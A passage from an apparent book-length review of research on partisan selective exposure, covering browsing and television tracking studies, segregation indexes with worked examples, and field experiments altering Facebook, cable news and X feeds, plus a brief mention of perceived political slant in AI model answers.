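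Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed 10,007 Americans answers from 24 AI models on 30 political topics. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers that people judged to be unslanted. Agreement still mattered, because each party rated answers slanted its own way more highly than the other party did. People may also judge an answer to be unslanted because they agree with it.

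Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance, which avoids part of this problem because the answers change. People then saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Republicans may want neutral answers, or they may simply like agreement, since a left-leaning model moves closer to their views when it becomes neutral. Democrats provide a better test, because the same change should make them less interested if they like agreement and more interested if they want balance.

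## Tracking data on what people read, watch and click

Laboratory experiments measure what people choose from a short list supplied by researchers. For decades, researchers studied how one-sided people's everyday news diets were by asking them what they had read and heard. The finding that most steady partisans in Erie County saw more of their own side's material comes from such interviews.

### Why self-reports mislead

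In *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, Mangold, Schoch and Stier (2024) point out that people exaggerate how much news they follow because it makes them look good. They also forget what they read online, especially when they arrived through a link. Surveys can cover only a handful of outlets, so they miss small partisan sites.

These errors can hide selective exposure. Suppose our voter opens the newspaper that favours the wage bill on 20 days in a month and the opposing newspaper on two. If a survey asks which papers she has read recently, she truthfully ticks both, and her reading looks balanced. In a log of her browsing, 91 per cent of her visits to the two papers would be to her own side's.

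In *Measure for Measure*, Guess checked survey answers against people's web browser histories. Other researchers pay volunteers to install software that records every page they visit, or use meters that record what is on a household's television. Companies such as Facebook also hold records of what they showed users and what users clicked.

Most browser studies miss activity in phone apps, and the logs don't show whether anyone read the page on the screen. The volunteers may also be unusual. In one American study from 2016, fewer than one in seven of the people who answered the first survey agreed to install the tracking software, and those who did were slightly more interested in politics than the rest.

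### The isolation index

The usual starting point is Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, a working paper that a journal published in 2011. They borrowed their measure from research on racial segregation. An outlet's conservative share is the percentage of its visitors who are conservative, leaving out anyone who is neither liberal nor conservative. A person's conservative exposure is the average of those shares across the outlets she visits. The isolation index is the average exposure of conservatives minus the average exposure of liberals:

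$$S = \sum_j \frac{\text{cons}_j}{\text{cons}}\cdot\frac{\text{cons}_j}{\text{visits}_j} \;-\; \sum_j \frac{\text{lib}_j}{\text{lib}}\cdot\frac{\text{cons}_j}{\text{visits}_j}$$

Here $\text{cons}_j$ and $\text{lib}_j$ are the conservative and liberal visits to outlet $j$, $\text{visits}_j$ is their sum, and $\text{cons}$ and $\text{lib}$ are the totals for all outlets.

Suppose five conservatives and five liberals each read one of two outlets:

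| | Read outlet A (80% conservative) | Read outlet B (20% conservative) | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 4 | 1 | 68% |
| Liberals | 1 | 4 | 32% |

The index is 68 − 32 = 36 points, or 0.36. It would be zero if all ten read the same outlet, and 100 if the two groups shared no outlet.

With two equal outlets like these, the index is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of each outlet's audience that comes from its own side. A 60 per cent share gives an index of 4 points, and a 90 per cent share gives 64. Audiences can therefore lean noticeably to one side even when the index is in single digits. The index measures who else uses an outlet, not what it publishes, so it would still be 36 if A and B printed identical articles.

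Gentzkow and Shapiro used 2009 data on the audiences of 119 news and opinion sites. The data came from a company that tracks people's browsing and had asked roughly 12,000 of them about their political outlook. For television and newspapers they used a survey of 51,354 people, and for personal contacts they used a survey that asked people how many strong liberals and strong conservatives they knew.

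| Setting | Isolation index (points) |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Web news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Workplace | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhood | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

On the web, the average conservative's exposure to conservatives was 60.6 per cent, about the same as for someone who got all her news from USA Today's site. The average liberal's was 53.1 per cent, about the same as for someone who used only CNN's site. If visitors to each site were paired at random, 45 per cent of the pairs would consist of a liberal and a conservative. If everyone used the same site, the figure would be 49 per cent.

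The index was low for two reasons. The four largest sites, all with fairly mixed audiences, received more than half of all visits, and people who used extreme sites usually used others too. For example, visitors to the site of Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host, were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the New York Times.

The gap between web news and personal contacts is probably smaller than the table suggests. The survey counted only friends and relatives with strong views, whereas the web figures include people who called themselves "somewhat" liberal or conservative. Leaving out mild partisans makes a person's contacts look more one-sided. But the comparison still shows that people also hear one-sided views offline. Tucker and Nagler (2025) linked the voter records of 180 million Americans to Twitter data in *The relationship between offline partisan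 geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*. They also argue that people who blame social media for echo chambers overlook how much the parties' supporters already live apart.

### Close to the centre, but with few sources

A low average doesn't mean that people read widely. *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016) uses three months of browsing records from 1.2 million Americans in 2013. It focuses on the 50,383 people (4 per cent of the total) who had read at least ten serious news articles and two opinion pieces.

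They scored each outlet by the share of its readers who had voted Republican, which they estimated from how the outlet's popularity varied between counties. This method is rough, and it put the Wall Street Journal at 0.39, to the left of CNN at 0.42, although many people think of the Journal as conservative.

Each reader's score is the average score of the outlets she read. Two-thirds of readers scored between 0.41 and 0.54. Two randomly chosen readers typically differed by 0.11, which is the distance between ABC News (0.48) and Fox News (0.59).

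Of the readers Flaxman and colleagues studied, 78 per cent got most of their news from a single publication, and 94 per cent from one or two. Among readers away from the political centre, fewer than 5 per cent of the partisan articles they opened came from the other side's outlets. The researchers conclude that nearly everyone in their sample was in an echo chamber in this sense, though usually that of a mainstream outlet.

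The distance between readers also depended on how they reached an article:

| Route | News reports | Opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| News aggregator | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Directly to the outlet's site | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Social media or web email | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Search and social media were associated with larger distances between readers but also with more variety in what each person read. An example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a liberal goes directly to CNN (0.42) and a conservative to NBC News (0.50), which puts them 0.08 apart. Through a search engine, the liberal reads the Huffington Post (0.35), CNN and Yahoo News (0.47), while the conservative reads Yahoo News, NBC News and Fox News. Each now has three sources, including one in common, but their averages are 0.11 apart.

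Few readers reached news through the routes that worry people most, such as social media. They went directly to the outlet for 79 per cent of news reports and 67 per cent of opinion pieces, and only about one in 300 clicks on Facebook links led to a serious news article. Opinion made up only 6 per cent of the serious news they read.

### Wider gaps in the 2016 campaign

Guess (2021), in *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, used browsing data recorded by tracking software in 2015 and 2016. The polling firm YouGov supplied survey answers from the same people, according to the NYU Center for Data Science. Guess scored the slant of each person's online media diet and compared the spread of scores among Democrats and Republicans. The two spreads overlapped by nearly 65 per cent in 2015 and about 50 per cent in 2016, where 100 per cent would mean they were identical. Most people had fairly moderate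 diets, and a small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of visits to slanted sites.

Peterson, Goel and Iyengar, in *Partisan selective exposure in online news consumption*, tracked 1,076 Americans from August 2016 until the election. They calculated Gentzkow and Shapiro's index using parties instead of ideologies and got 0.21, compared with 0.07 in 2009. If there were only two outlets, one for each side and equal in size, that change would mean each side's share of its own outlet's audience rose from 63 to 73 per cent. By Flaxman and colleagues' measure, the distance between readers rose from 0.11 in 2013 to 0.25 in 2016.

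The change was too large to dismiss, but its cause is uncertain. Neither earlier study covered a presidential campaign, so part of the rise may have been temporary. The samples also differed, and Peterson and colleagues could not check how closely their volunteers resembled those in the earlier studies. Changes in how people reached the news explain little of the rise, because the distance grew for every route and each route's share of visits hardly changed.

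Tyler, Grimmer and Iyengar (2022), in *Partisan Enclaves and Information Bazaars*, looked at where Democrats' and Republicans' reading still overlapped in 2016. Most of the overlap was on portals such as Yahoo, MSN and AOL, which people visit for email, games and celebrity gossip. Reading a headline there after checking email does not mean someone was looking for balanced news. When Democrats and Republicans went to dedicated news sites, they mostly went to different ones.

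Tyler and colleagues also tested whether people read more news when it hurts the other side. On 7 October, a tape of Donald Trump boasting about making unwanted sexual advances emerged, and Democrats read more political news than expected. On 28 October, the FBI reopened its investigation into Hillary Clinton, and Republicans' news visits rose to around two standard deviations above the level expected for a Friday in late October. Debates and ordinary campaign days produced no such difference between the parties.

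These bursts suggest that partisans enjoy bad news about their opponents, but there are other explanations. A Republican who had thought the race was lost learned on 28 October that it might not be, and so had a good reason to read more. Like-minded outlets may also have given the story more space. An increase in one party's reading also doesn't show that the other party avoided the news.

The studies by Tyler and colleagues and by Peterson and colleagues cover almost the same dates and about the same number of people, and Shanto Iyengar worked on both. The studies may well have used the same panel, so we should not count them as independent confirmations.

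### Looking inside the outlet

Most tracking studies score outlets, so they miss choices between articles. If all ten readers in the earlier example read the same newspaper, the index is zero, even if the conservatives read only its editorials and the liberals only its news reports. Gentzkow and Shapiro checked for this problem by looking at days when one big event dominated the news, such as the 2008 presidential election. People had less room on those days to pick different stories from the same site, and the index was no higher than usual.

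Peterson and colleagues also paid people to rate the slant of 55,000 election articles. The index was 0.21 for all news visits and 0.33 for visits to election stories. Among election stories, it was 0.33 for those rated neutral, 0.39 for moderately slanted ones and 0.42 for strongly slanted ones. The ratings were unreliable, since two people who rated the same article often disagreed about whether it was slanted at all. They were also used only to group the articles, and the index still depended on each outlet's audience.

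Opposing partisans mostly didn't use the same outlets more often when a story favoured neither side, which suggests that they don't choose outlets only to read flattering stories. They may go to their usual outlet for neutral coverage because they trust it more or out of habit. They may also have expected a slanted story before they opened the page.

Mangold and colleagues followed 7,775 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States for three months in 2019, and trained a text classifier to separate political articles from sport, weather and other news. News made up only 0.8 per cent of website visits in the United States and 2.7 per cent in Spain, the highest share. In every country, at least half the participants never spent more than two minutes on a political article.

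Those who did read about politics were more one-sided in their political reading than in the rest of their news. To measure variety, Mangold and colleagues divided outlets into left, centre and right and calculated

$$D = 1 - (\text{left share}^2 + \text{centre share}^2 + \text{right share}^2)$$

Someone who reads nine political articles from left-wing outlets and one from a centrist outlet has $D = 1 - (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18$. Average scores ranged from about 0.4 in Spain, counting all visits of at least three seconds, to below 0.2 in the United States, counting only visits of at least two minutes. A typical reader therefore got most of their political news from a single camp. That camp could be the centre, so someone who read only centrist outlets would score zero without being in a partisan echo chamber.

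The isolation index for political news was also higher for long visits than for short ones, and in the United States it approached 0.3. In Garrett's laboratory study, by contrast, people spent longer on opposing articles once they had opened them. The results may differ because Garrett's participants knew that he was studying their choices, while people at home can close an opposing article at once. The long visits may also come mainly from committed partisans, who choose like-minded outlets from the start.

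### Television

Many Americans get most of their news from television, which studies of web browsing leave out. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, used data from 2016 to 2019 from panels run by the ratings company Nielsen. In an average month, the panels covered about 85,000 television viewers and 60,000 people browsing on computers. In their main analysis, the researchers classed a person as partisan-segregated in a given month if she spent at least half of her news time on one side's outlets. They counted CNN and MSNBC as left-wing channels and Fox News as right-wing.

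By this definition, television segregated about 17 per cent of Americans and the web about 4 per cent. The television figure peaked at 23 per cent in November 2016. It also depends a lot on whether CNN counts as partisan and on how one-sided a diet has to be:

| Definition | Left | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of news time, CNN counts as left | 8.7% | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| Half of news time, only MSNBC counts as left | 3.6% | 8.4% | 12.0% |
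| Three-quarters of news time, CNN counts as left | 5.9% | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Three-quarters of news time, only MSNBC counts as left | 2.1% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

With the strictest definitions, the web figure falls to about 1 per cent, so television stays well ahead either way.

One-sided news diets often didn't last. Roughly one in four segregated television viewers and one in 20 segregated web readers still met the definition six months later. Muise and colleagues estimate that only about 4 per cent of Americans were in long-lasting television echo chambers. But this way of counting exaggerates how much people change, because a viewer who spends 52 per cent of her news time with Fox one month and 48 per cent the next no longer counts as segregated.

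The partisan minority also watched far more news. Muise and colleagues grouped viewers with similar news diets and found that the three most partisan groups made up 21 per cent of the population but accounted for 64 per cent of all television news minutes. Viewers in the MSNBC group averaged nearly two hours a day, compared with 21 minutes in one group that relied on broadcast news.

This seems to contradict Gentzkow and Shapiro, who found cable news less segregated than the web. Their data came from viewers' self-reports about the late 2000s, before some of the growth in partisan audiences, and they counted days of viewing rather than minutes. Suppose someone watches her favourite channel for two hours and the opposing channel for ten minutes every day. Her viewing is perfectly balanced if we count days, but 92 per cent of it goes to her own side if we count minutes.

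Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, linked viewing records to administrative and survey data to see who the viewers were. According to a summary by PoliSciData, about one American in seven watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month. About two-thirds of partisan viewers belong to the party that their channel favours, and relatively few of those also watch the other side's channel. However, many are only weakly attached to their party, and weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party together make up more than half of the audience.

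Broockman and Kalla argue that people can form a habit of watching a channel for reasons unrelated to politics, and so end up watching news with a slant they don't fully share. A viewer might like the presenters, or want something on while she cooks. Hours of viewing are therefore weak evidence that people prefer news they agree with or trust it more. PsyPost also notes that some of the data describe households rather than individuals. If a husband watches Fox and his wife watches MSNBC, the household's record looks balanced although neither person's viewing is.

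### Why the figures differ so much

Much of the disagreement disappears once we put the indexes on the same scale. The last column below converts each index into the share of an outlet's audience that would come from its own side in the example with two equal outlets.

| Study and year of data | What it counts | Index | Own-side share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2009 | All web news | 0.075 | 64% |
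| Peterson and colleagues, 2016 | All web news | 0.21 | 73% |
| Mangold and colleagues, 2019 (United States) | Political articles, long visits | Almost 0.3 | About 77% |
| Peterson and colleagues, 2016 | Election stories | 0.33 | 79% |
| Peterson and colleagues, 2016 | Strongly slanted election stories | 0.42 | 82% |

People's reading is more one-sided the more narrowly a study focuses on political news. The figure for all news correctly includes the sport and weather coverage that people share with their political opponents, but it is a poor guide to how they learn about a wage bill.

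Averages also depend on whether we count people or minutes. Suppose 90 light viewers each watch ten minutes of news a day, a fifth of it partisan, and ten heavy viewers each watch two hours, 95 per cent of it partisan. The partisan share of each person's viewing averages 27.5 per cent, but 63 per cent of all minutes watched are partisan. The average across people matters more for an election, where each voter counts once, while the share of minutes matters more to a channel that sells advertising, which may explain why partisan programmes can thrive when most people rarely watch them.

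The United States is also a poor guide to other countries. Mangold and colleagues found that political reading was more one-sided than other news reading in all six countries they studied, but the gap between liberals and conservatives was largest in the United States, followed by Spain and Italy. American conservatives stood out because many read mainly Fox News or outlets further to the right. Readers elsewhere who rely only on studies of American browsing could overestimate how divided their own news audiences are.

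### Whose choice it was

Researchers can't tell from a browsing log alone whether people saw content that matches their views because they prefer it or because their surroundings exposed them to it, which is called de facto exposure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress this difference between what a system shows people and what they prefer in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*.

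A platform's own records can help, because they cover each stage between a story's publication and a click. Here is an invented example for one liberal Facebook user:

| Stage | Stories | From the other side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection of news on the platform | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Shared by her friends | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Shown in her feed | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| Clicked | 10 | 2 | 20% |

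The share of stories that oppose the user's views falls from 40% to 20% between the first stage and the last. Her friends account for 10 percentage points of that drop, the ranking algorithm for 2 and her own clicks for 8.

In *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015), then researchers at the company, used real data to study how friends, ranking and clicks affect the news people see. Together, these reduced exposure to opposing news by more than 25 per cent for conservatives and nearly 50 per cent for liberals, compared with a random selection. They also point to earlier research in which much of the information people saw on Facebook came from friends they rarely interacted with. Such friends may bring in views that closer friends don't share.

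Even with complete records, the stages don't cleanly separate choice from curation. If the algorithm puts opposing stories at the bottom of the feed, a user will click on fewer of them even if she has no preference. If it learned to do so from her past clicks, part of its effect reflects her own earlier choices. Her friends are partly her choice too, though she probably didn't choose her relatives or colleagues for their political views.

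*'Strong' Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude* (Hendrix, 2022) describes a similar comparison for search engines. During the 2018 and 2020 American elections, researchers at Stanford, Northeastern and Rutgers recorded both the results that Google showed people and the results they clicked. The news people engaged with was more partisan than the news Google had shown them, and this was especially true of strong Republicans. This is good evidence that users' own choices matter.

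If anything, the comparison understates the user's role. The wording of a search can already tilt the results, as in the earlier minimum wage example, and a study that compares only the results and the clicks would attribute that tilt to the search engine.

Curation can also make the news people see less one-sided. In Mangold and colleagues' data, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' political news was smallest when they arrived through portals, larger when they came from Facebook or Twitter, and largest when they used a search engine or went straight to a news site. People who use portals may care less about politics to begin with, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the portals. Scharkow and Breuer studied browsing by more than 7,000 people in six democracies and found that search engines and social media led people to more news than they would otherwise have seen.

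Sometimes people's reading changes because a source disappears, even though neither they nor an algorithm has changed. Rutgers University reported in 2026 that the loss of local newspapers drives Americans towards partisan news. Suppose our voter reads ten articles a week: five in a local paper that favours neither side, three in a like-minded national outlet and two in an opposing one. The local paper closes, and she divides all ten articles between the other two outlets in the same proportions as before. The like-minded share of her reading rises from 30 to 60 per cent, although she doesn't enjoy agreement or trust her side's outlet more than she used to. A town that loses its newspaper may also be losing jobs and residents, though, so the fairest comparison is with similar towns that kept theirs.

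## Field experiments that change what people see

Suppose Republicans who watch Fox News every evening rate the Democratic Party at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, while Republicans who never watch it rate the party at 32. This 12-point gap doesn't tell us what Fox did to its viewers, because people who already disliked Democrats are more likely to watch. The gap has two parts:

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{effect of watching} + \text{gap that would exist anyway}$$

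If the viewers would have given the Democrats 23 without Fox, the channel accounts for only 3 of the 12 points. But nobody can observe what they would have given without Fox. Researchers can compare viewers with non-viewers of the same age, income and party loyalty, but some viewers will still dislike Democrats for reasons that no survey measured.

Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides who watches and the groups are large, watchers and non-watchers will have disliked Democrats about equally beforehand, so any later difference beyond chance comes from watching. Laboratory researchers randomly assign people a short clip or a single article. At home, though, people can skip the article, forget it, or offset it by reading more of their own side's news. In a field experiment, researchers randomly change one thing in people's ordinary lives, such as which outlets they follow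 on Facebook, and otherwise let them behave as usual.

Some people will decline the offer to change what they see. If half accept, and the offer shifts the whole group's average rating by 1 point, it must have shifted those who accepted by 2 points on average, assuming it had no effect on those who refused. Researchers often report both figures.

### New outlets in the Facebook feed

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) reports an experiment with 37,494 American Facebook users recruited in early 2018. Levy offered a random third up to four liberal outlets to follow, such as HuffPost, and another third up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. The rest received no offer. He paid nobody to accept, and Facebook's algorithm determined which of the outlets' posts people saw. Of those offered opposing outlets, 48 per cent followed at least one, compared with 59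 per cent of those offered like-minded outlets. About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey.

Levy recorded the feeds and browsing of 1,835 participants. In the first two weeks, people who were offered opposing outlets saw about 31 more posts from those outlets, in a feed of more than 2,300 posts. Visits to the outlets' websites rose from 1.7 to about 3 per person. Together, the liberal and conservative offers shifted the average slant of the news sites people visited by 14 per cent of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives.

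Participants could easily have offset this change by unfollowing the outlets or visiting their usual sites more, but few unfollowed the outlets within two weeks, and the rest of their news reading hardly changed. Levy concludes that people often read news just because it is in front of them. Convenience therefore explains some news choices that we might otherwise attribute to enjoying agreement or trusting one's own side.

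The offers had no detectable effect on issue opinions. On an index of 20 questions about matters in the news, such as tariffs and the investigation into Russian interference, the estimated effect was 0.005 standard deviations. The upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval was less than 1 per cent of the gap between liberals and conservatives.

Affective polarisation was slightly lower among people offered opposing outlets than among those offered like-minded ones, by 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.06 for those who accepted. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap in people's warmth towards the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller, or 0.96 for those who accepted. That gap grew by 4 to 11 degrees between 1996 and 2016, depending on the survey sample. Levy suggests that participants came to understand the other party's reasons without finding them persuasive. He found no sign that they had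 learned many new facts or had come to see the other party as less extreme.

Among people in the experiment who received no offer, those with more one-sided feeds were more hostile to the other party. Levy estimates that the effect of the feed was only 26 to 34 per cent as large as this correlation suggests, so much of the correlation probably reflects hostile people choosing one-sided news. The estimate is imprecise because few participants both shared their browsing and answered the second survey.

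People offered like-minded outlets saw about 64 extra posts from those outlets, twice as many as people offered opposing outlets saw from theirs. They followed slightly more of the outlets and used Facebook slightly more, but most of the difference came from the algorithm, which showed people fewer posts from an opposing outlet even after they had followed it. Bakshy and colleagues had found a much smaller role for the algorithm, but they studied stories shared by people's existing friends. Levy's participants had just followed outlets that many would not have sought out, and the algorithm may have predicted from their past behaviour that they would not click on the posts.

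### New home pages and new channels

In *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021), Guess, Barberá and colleagues asked a third of their 1,037 participants to make Fox News their browser home page for a month during the 2018 midterm campaign, and another third to use HuffPost. Both groups also followed their assigned outlet on Facebook and subscribed to its newsletters. Records of about 19 million web visits showed that their news reading was still different at least eight weeks later.

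These field experiments found little effect on people's opinions or their feelings towards the parties. But University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions* (2021) reports that participants who saw more partisan news, whether from the left or the right, came to trust the mainstream press less. This could matter later even if nobody's opinions had changed, because people who distrust mainstream outlets will learn less from them. News on social media needn't reduce trust. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* describes an experiment in which researchers paid social media users to follow news organisations, and trust rose.

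David Broockman and Joshua Kalla made a larger change to what people watched. According to the journalism magazine CJR (2022), they recruited roughly 800 regular Fox News viewers in 2020, 92 per cent of them Republicans, who said they watched about 14 hours of Fox a week. They paid more than 300 of these viewers, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and quizzed them to check that they had. Those viewers watched nearly six hours of CNN a week for a month, or about 25 hours in all.

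Their opinions changed on several issues that CNN and Fox had covered very differently, including the pandemic and voting by mail. Their attitudes to policing, climate change and race changed little, and Trump's supporters did not switch to Biden. This experiment is better evidence about issue opinions than about dislike of the other party.

In an interview with Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla attributed the result to what they call partisan coverage filtering, where a channel leaves out news that would hurt its own side. A Fox viewer could interpret everything she saw fairly and still not know how badly the pandemic was going, because Fox rarely mentioned it. CNN supplied the missing news, much as the second newspaper does for Mullainathan and Shleifer's conscientious reader. However, participants watched CNN instead of Fox, so we can't tell how much of the effect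 came from watching more CNN and how much from watching less Fox.

Broockman told The College Fix that viewers went back to Fox, and to their earlier beliefs, once the payments stopped. He also told PolitiFact that partisan channels have power partly because their viewers "don't want to watch alternatives". The experiment shows that opposing news can persuade committed partisans, but that many won't watch it for long unless someone pays them.

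### The question of backlash

Showing people opposing views could also strengthen the views they already hold. When Taber and Lodge's students read opposing arguments, for example, they spent their time looking for ways to attack them, and someone who thinks of ten objections to an article may finish it more certain of their original view.

The best-known evidence for such a backlash comes from Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They paid Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted 24 messages a day from politicians and other opinion leaders on the opposing side. Conservatives who followed the liberal account became more conservative on policy, while liberals who followed the conservative account showed no clear change.

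Later researchers have mostly found no backlash. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) tried to create conditions in which one should appear. They paid liberals to read political articles on far-right sites such as Breitbart, and conservatives to read sites such as Mother Jones. The 958 participants came from a panel whose members also shared their browsing data. A third were in a comparison group, and the rest were asked to read six articles over 12 days and write down their reactions.

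Participants' opinions on five issues, including immigration and gun control, did not become more extreme, and they felt no more hostile towards the other party. On some issues, they became slightly more hostile towards people who disagreed with them, but this result disappeared once Casas and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run. Even people with strong political identities showed no backlash. Casas and colleagues also cite three experiments by Guess and Coppock, who concluded that backlash is the exception.

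These results don't show that Bail and colleagues were wrong, because their participants could have seen many more messages. They could have seen about 720 in a month, compared with six articles in the later experiment and about two extra posts a day in Levy's. The sources also differed. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* notes that Levy used news outlets, whereas Bail and colleagues used opinion leaders. A news report on the wage bill may annoy our voter less than a politician mocking people who support it.

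Levy offers another explanation. In his experiment, a conservative who can't stand MSNBC could turn down the offer. Bail and colleagues paid people to keep following the account and checked every week that they did, so their sample probably included more people who would normally avoid such messages. If those are the people who get angry, both results could be right.

### People who would never have watched

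When an experiment assigns people to watch either a partisan programme or a cooking show, the partisan programme might have a large average effect only because it changes the views of people who would always choose the cooking show at home. In their 2013 book *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?*, Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson dealt with this by letting some participants choose what to watch, with entertainment among the options. Partisan programmes had weaker effects when people could change the channel.

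Comparing forced viewing with free choice can show whom a programme affects. Suppose researchers randomly divide people into three groups. They assign the first two groups a programme to watch and let the third choose, and 20 per cent of the third group choose the partisan programme. The researchers then measure everyone's support for a wage bill on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | Average support |
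|---|---|
| Everyone must watch the cooking show | 50.0 |
| Everyone must watch the partisan programme | 54.2 |
| Everyone chooses | 50.2 |

Forcing everyone to watch the partisan programme raises support by 4.2 points. But the first and third groups differ only because 20 per cent of the third group chose the partisan programme. If $p$ is the share who choose it, then

$$\text{effect on choosers} = \frac{50.2-50.0}{p} = \frac{0.2}{0.2} = 1$$

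In the same way, the second and third groups differ only because the other 80 per cent of the third group avoided the programme:

$$\text{effect on avoiders} = \frac{54.2-50.2}{1-p} = \frac{4.0}{0.8} = 5$$

The programme therefore has five times as much effect on people who would never watch it as on its usual audience. At home, where people choose what to watch, it would raise average support by only 0.2 points. The calculation assumes that a programme has the same effect on a person whether they choose it or a researcher assigns it. That might be wrong if people resent being told what to watch.

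With three or more options, the free-choice group mixes too many kinds of people for this simple calculation to work. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues (2019) therefore asked participants which source they preferred before randomly giving them either a free choice or an assigned source. This let them estimate a source's effect separately for people who would choose it and people who wouldn't. They found that partisan media could persuade both its regular audience and people who normally avoid it, so the effects of forced viewing don't come only from people who would never watch.

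This approach depends on people knowing what they would choose. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues checked how much their results could change if stated preferences didn't match actual choices. Some of the same researchers later used browsing records instead. The results based on stated preferences had suggested that opposing sources might persuade people, but those based on browsing records suggested that people with one-sided media diets changed their attitudes very little.

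An outlet's name can also matter, apart from what the article says. *Political and affective polarisation in a democracy in crisis* describes a Spanish experiment that combined forced and free choice. Participants read an article about immigration from a like-minded outlet, an opposing outlet or an entertainment outlet. The article didn't always match the outlet's usual position, so the researchers could separate the effect of the article's content from that of the outlet's name.

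The field experiments differ in how much choice they leave people. Levy's results for people who accepted an opposing outlet show what a suggestion can do, so they are the better guide to what Facebook could achieve by recommending different pages. They don't cover the 52 per cent who turned down every opposing outlet. Broockman and Kalla deliberately studied people who hardly ever watched CNN, which makes their result more useful than Levy's for understanding what Fox viewers are missing.

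### Fewer like-minded posts before the 2020 election

Another experiment on Facebook took away like-minded content instead of adding opposing news. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, which had no right to block the results. For three months from 24 September 2020, they moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a random half of 23,377 users. Multiplying their percentages by the total number of posts people saw gives these daily averages:

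| Source of posts | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 143 (54%) | 92 (36%) |
| Opposing | 55 (21%) | 71 (28%) |
| Neither | 68 (26%) | 92 (36%) |

Participants saw a third fewer like-minded posts, but most of the replacements came from sources that leaned neither way. They also saw less uncivil language and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. But they became more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they did see, which suggests that changing their feeds had not weakened their preference for views like their own.

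Neither issue opinions nor affective polarisation changed measurably. Nyhan and colleagues tested eight main outcomes, including how extreme people's ideology was and whether they believed false claims about the election. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 of zero. The eighth estimate was a 0.056 increase in loyalty to one's own side on candidates and voting.

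### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, switching feeds did change opinions, but only in one direction. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The chronological feed showed only posts from accounts they followed, while X's algorithmic feed added posts from other accounts. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

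The table shows the effect of switching feeds, compared with staying on the old one, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative opinions on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Party loyalty and affective polarisation | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |

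Among people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25 per cent said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no effect. A small sample can't explain this, because about three times as many people took part in that side of the experiment as in the other.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them during the experiment. Other users switched the algorithm off but kept the accounts they already followed, so those accounts' posts stayed in their feeds. This explanation is plausible, but it combines evidence from these two groups, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may have differed in ways they couldn't measure.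 A better test would switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same users.

The algorithm promoted conservative posts to everyone, so the experiment is also not a simple test of like-minded news. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent, but their views hardly changed and there was no sign of a backlash. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the shift, though the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably. If they did, the algorithm increased issue polarisation between the parties' supporters without increasing affective polarisation. Levy found the reverse pattern, in which feelings changed but opinions didn't.

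The algorithm's measured effect on people's feeds also depends on which posts researchers count. In a two-week experiment on the same platform, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) found that the news links in the algorithmic feed were less like-minded and less extreme than those in the chronological feed. News links also made up only 0.9 per cent of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 3.3 per cent in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues similarly found that the algorithm favoured activists and entertainment over news organisations, so a study that counted only news links would have missed the activists' posts.

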